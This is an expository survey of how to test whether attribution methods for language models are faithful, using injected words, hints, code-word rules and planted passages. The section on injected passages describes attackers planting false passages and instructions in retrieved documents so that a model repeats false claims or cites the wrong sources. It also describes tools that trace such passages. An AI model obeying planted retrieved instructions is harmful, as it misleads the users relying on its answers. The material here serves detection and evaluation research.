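Each token of the answer is an output when the model writes it and an input for every later token, so "Which words mattered?" has several possible meanings. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help predict that an adjective comes next, but "black" is the reason the adjective is "noir". An attribution over the prompt and the partial answer may give most of the credit to "Le chien est". This correctly describes how the model predicted the next token,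 but is misleading about how the prompt shaped the translation.

Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy. Suppose a model invents a fact in a summary, and a heatmap marks mostly the earlier words of the summary. A developer might conclude that the source document had no influence on the invented fact, although the method never separated the document's influence from that of the earlier words.

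To see how large the effect can be, Nguyen applied integrated gradients to short answers from a small open model, OLMoE, on 120 factual questions. The earlier words of the answer received 29% of the attribution, the question 25%, and the system prompt, which contains general instructions, 10%. The remaining 36% went to the markers that structure the conversation. When Nguyen held the partial answer fixed and computed attributions only for the prompt, the ranking of the prompt tokens changed, with a rank correlation of 0.63 between the two rankings.

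A test has to measure what the attribution explains. If the attribution explains an existing answer in terms of the prompt, the tester should change only the prompt and measure the new probability of that same answer. Letting the model write a new answer tests something else, because the new text may differ for reasons unrelated to the old answer.

### Making the answer known without training from scratch

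Training a large language model from scratch for each test would be far too expensive, but a tester can fine-tune an existing one. Eshuijs and colleagues did this on a small scale when they fine-tuned GPT-2 on text that tied actors' names to sentiment. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters on selected documents. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and ran all their experiments on two graphics processors.

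The procedures for classifiers need only small changes to work on large language models. The tester fine-tunes the model on reviews with random labels and injected words, asks it to answer "positive" or "negative", and checks its accuracy on new reviews. The tester then uses the attribution method to explain the probability of that one-word answer. No one appears to have published this complete test for a current generative model, with both proof that the model uses the injected word and scores for the attributions to the prompt's tokens.

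A cheaper substitute is to put a hint into the prompt and leave the model unchanged. The tester measures the effect of the hint on an answer y as

effect = log p(y | prompt with the hint) − log p(y | prompt without the hint)

In an invented example, a prompt asks which of two breweries is older and includes the hint "A colleague is sure it is the second one." If the hint raises the probability of "the second" from 0.03 to 0.97, it clearly caused the change, and an explanation of the answer should mark it. If the probability rises from 0.60 to 0.97, the model might well have given the same answer without the hint, so an explanation that marks other words could be partly right. A good hint therefore points to an answer that the model would almost never give without it, which serves the same purpose as label reassignment.

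Removing a hint that the tester added leaves a normal prompt, while an ordinary deletion test may damage the prompt by removing words that an explanation selected. Comparing outputs with and without the hint also doesn't depend on the explanation, so it can establish the right answer in advance.

A hint can't fully replace fine-tuning, because a model may process a hint in its prompt differently from a shortcut it learned over thousands of examples. If a method succeeds with hints, that is good evidence that it can find influential words in a prompt, but weaker evidence that it can reveal what a model learned in training.

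### Code words in the prompt

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, ran the closest thing to an injected-feature test on current models. Delaunay tested decision models, which companies began releasing in September 2026. These models are built from language models but return probabilities for a fixed list of options instead of writing text.

The models had to judge how urgently a patient needs care. Each patient note described a routine case, to which the models assigned a probability of "immediate" below 0.02. Delaunay added an instruction to choose "immediate" if the note contained a code word such as "velvet" or "cobalt", and put the word into the note. With one code word, the probability was about 0.98, and it fell below 0.01 when Delaunay removed the word. Other rules required two words together, or accepted any one of two or three. In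 the last type, the note also contained a decoy that appeared in the instruction but did not trigger the rule.

The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, followed the rule in only 33.7% of cases, compared with 88% to 97% for models with at least 4 billion. Delaunay scored explanations only where the model had followed the rule.

The table gives precision for four of the models together, with k set to the number of code words. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from up to 512 versions of a note, each with different words removed.

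| Rule | Deleting one word at a time | LIME | KernelSHAP | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Either of two words | 0.714 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Any of three words | 0.643 | 0.571 | 1.000 | 0.405 |
| Both of two words | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.231 |
| One word, with a decoy | 0.958 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

All three methods are perfect with a single code word, so that test gives no reason to prefer one over another, as with the single token on the LSTM. When any of three code words is enough, deleting one changes almost nothing because the other two remain. LIME has a milder version of this problem. If it removes each word half the time, three quarters of the copies without "velvet" still contain another code word. The average output is then 1 with "velvet" and 0.75 without it, and this gap of 0.25 is easier to miss amid random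 variation.

KernelSHAP avoids the problem because Shapley values also include cases where the other code words are absent. Adding the words back to the note in random order puts each of the three code words before the other two a third of the time. Only the first code word added raises the probability, so each gets a third of the credit.

The perfect scores are encouraging, but each row is based on only 22 to 28 evaluations, and the code words are arbitrary and have a very strong effect. The explanations also covered only the patient note. An explanation of the whole prompt would also have to mark the instruction that gives "velvet" its meaning.

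Correctly selecting two code words doesn't show whether the model needs both or only one. To find out, Delaunay measured how the effect of one word depends on whether another is present. With probabilities converted to log-odds, this method identified the either-of-two rule in all 28 evaluations. For the any-of-three rule, it identified the full pattern in 89.3% of evaluations, compared with 57.1% using plain probabilities, which barely change once they are close to 1.

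These measurements are practical because decision models are fast. An explanation with 512 altered inputs took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds on the faster models. Delaunay puts the time at 4 to 41 minutes for a generative model that writes its answer in a structured format or reasons step by step. This difference in speed may be one reason such tests are rare for generated text.

In the same study, on ordinary patient notes with no code words, KernelSHAP did better than deleting one word at a time on two deletion scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. But Delaunay also treated the sentences with the important symptoms as the known answer and checked how many of the top-ranked words came from them. The share was about 55% for deleting one word at a time, 48% for KernelSHAP and about 33% for a random ranking. Neither result settles which method is more faithful, because nobody had established that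 the model relied on all the words in those sentences.

### Injected passages and distractors

Many systems give a language model a long prompt of retrieved documents, and attackers can plant false passages among them. These passages can test attributions because the correct answer is known. If the model repeats a claim that only the planted passage supports, an attribution should point to that passage.

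In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested their method on 13 kinds of attack. To find the 5 most important of 200 passages, TracLLM first divides them into 10 groups of 20 and scores each group. It keeps the 5 highest-scoring groups, splits each in half and repeats until each group is a single passage. The method found 89% of the passages that the PoisonedRAG attack had planted in a question-answering dataset. That figure is recall, so it does not show how many passages the method reported that were not planted.

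An important passage can have a small average effect when it matters only in combination with another. "Alice is taller than Bob" helps answer whether Alice is taller than Charlie only if the prompt also contains "Bob is taller than Charlie". TracLLM therefore averages only the largest effects of adding a passage, such as the top 20%. The opposite problem arises when a planted instruction and a genuine passage lead to the same answer. Removing either one then changes little, and the tester can't be sure which one the model used, so the planted claim should be one that no other passage supports.

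Wang and colleagues also found that asking a model to cite its sources is unreliable, because an attacker can plant instructions telling it to cite the wrong ones. Llama 3's explanations of film texts had a different weakness, since they left out the sentence that determined the answer even though no attacker was involved.

*AttnTrace* (2025) evaluates a related method by its precision and recall against the planted texts, and by the attack's success rate before and after removing the texts the method identifies. If the method finds two of three planted passages but the attack still works after their removal, the success rate shows that the remaining passage was enough by itself.

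Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace influence through the earlier parts of answers that involve several steps of reasoning. Their method, CAGE, turns the direct influences on each generated sentence into shares that add to 1. In an invented example, a final answer depends 60% on an intermediate step that the model wrote and 40% on the second sentence of the prompt. The intermediate step depends 90% on the first sentence of the prompt and 10% on the second.

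| | Direct influence | Through the intermediate step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 0 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Second sentence | 0.4 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.46 |

A method that counts only direct influence would give the first sentence no credit, although it contributes more than half of the total.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on mathematics questions by inserting the words "Unrelated sentence." among the original sentences. They counted an original sentence as covered if its share of the attribution was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. With sentence deletion as the underlying method, CAGE raised coverage on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.262 to 0.437. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 combinations of model and method, but coverage never exceeded 0.64.

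The correct attribution is only partly known here. The inserted sentences are useless for the calculation, but nobody checked that the model used every original sentence, let alone equally. If a question says that Tom went to the shop on Monday, a faithful attribution might give that sentence almost no weight and score lower as a result. The deletion tests were more favorable to CAGE, which did better in all 40 comparisons on the same questions. For integrated gradients on the same Llama model, the deletion score improved while coverage fell slightly, from 0.160 to 0.151.

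### Knowledge from the prompt or from training

Deleting a passage from a prompt may barely change a model's output because the model has already learned the passage's content. Trinh and colleagues examined this with 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. Each prompt contained three passages from documents they had used for fine-tuning and three from documents they had not. They ran four attribution methods, including TracLLM, on models before and after fine-tuning.

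Fine-tuning changed the rankings considerably. Agreement between the rankings before and after was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. Trinh and colleagues regard this as a fault, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned the same facts. But if the scores are meant to measure whether this model needed the passage, a lower score after fine-tuning may be correct. The scores also failed to show which passages came from the fine-tuning documents. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

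The known answer in this test is where each passage came from. This does not fully establish what the model used, because a model that has learned a fact can still read it from the prompt.

The study also shows how deletion tests can favor methods that work by deletion. ContextCite fits a linear model to the effects of removing passages, and AttriBoT approximates the effect of removing each one. When Trinh and colleagues measured how much the probability of an answer fell without the top-ranked passage, one of these two methods came first in all nine combinations of model and dataset. When they measured whether the model still answered the cybersecurity questions correctly, TracLLM came first in seven of nine settings. The datasets differ, so the comparison is loose, but the reason for the bias is clear, since the first test measures the same effect that ContextCite and AttriBoT estimate.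 *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* makes a similar point about Value Zeroing, which should in theory get the best deletion score because it directly measures the effect of zeroing out each feature.

Known-answer tests can also cover features inside a model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used 100 pairs of texts that differ by one small edit and checked whether attributions identified the internal features that the edit changed. The best methods reached an AUC of 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for removals, barely better than guessing. Similarly, maps for bird photographs often failed to show that a network was relying on the absence of a watermark. These scores are for internal features, so a method might do better or worse at marking words in a prompt.

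### Methods with only deletion tests

For several recent methods, the published evidence on input attributions comes only from removing or keeping parts of the prompt. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) trace the score of an output token back through the model in a single backward pass. They tested the resulting rankings by replacing some tokens' vectors with zeros. Their overall score is the probability of the correct answer when only the top-ranked tokens remain, minus its probability when those tokens are removed, averaged over different numbers of tokens. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

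| Method | Factual statements | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Average attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

These results look very different from those with injected words. Gradients do worse than random selection on two of the three tasks, whereas the L2 norm of the gradients found nearly every injected token in BERT. Attention does well on questions about a passage, but it barely marked the articles in beer reviews. The differences could come from the model, the task, the method for turning each gradient into one score, or the unnatural inputs that zeroing creates. A deletion test alone can't separate these explanations.

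Nguyen's experiments also rely on removing and restoring tokens. The rankings from integrated gradients beat random ones for 91% of the generated tokens in the deletion test and 78% in the insertion test. The rankings therefore contain some information, but beating a random order is only weak evidence that they are faithful.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* addresses models that return only text, with no probabilities. The paper states that open-ended generation has no known correct attribution. In its tests, the model writes one new answer from the selected sentences alone and another from the remaining sentences. The score is how well the first new answer preserves a chosen sentence of the original answer, minus how well the second does.

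On biographies written by Llama 3.1, the method scored 0.108 when a separate model judged whether the new text implied the original sentence. Selecting the prompt sentences that shared the most wording with the answer scored 0.060. But when the test measured similarity between sentences instead, the method scored 0.023 and matching words scored 0.240. Because the model writes new text each time, these scores also include variation unrelated to how it produced the original answer.

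Planted facts would make a clearer test for the biographies. A tester could add a sentence about an invented award to the prompt, confirm that the model mentions the award only when that sentence is present, and check whether the attribution for that part of the biography points to it. This requires no retraining or access to probabilities, so it would work even for models that outsiders can use only through a company's website.
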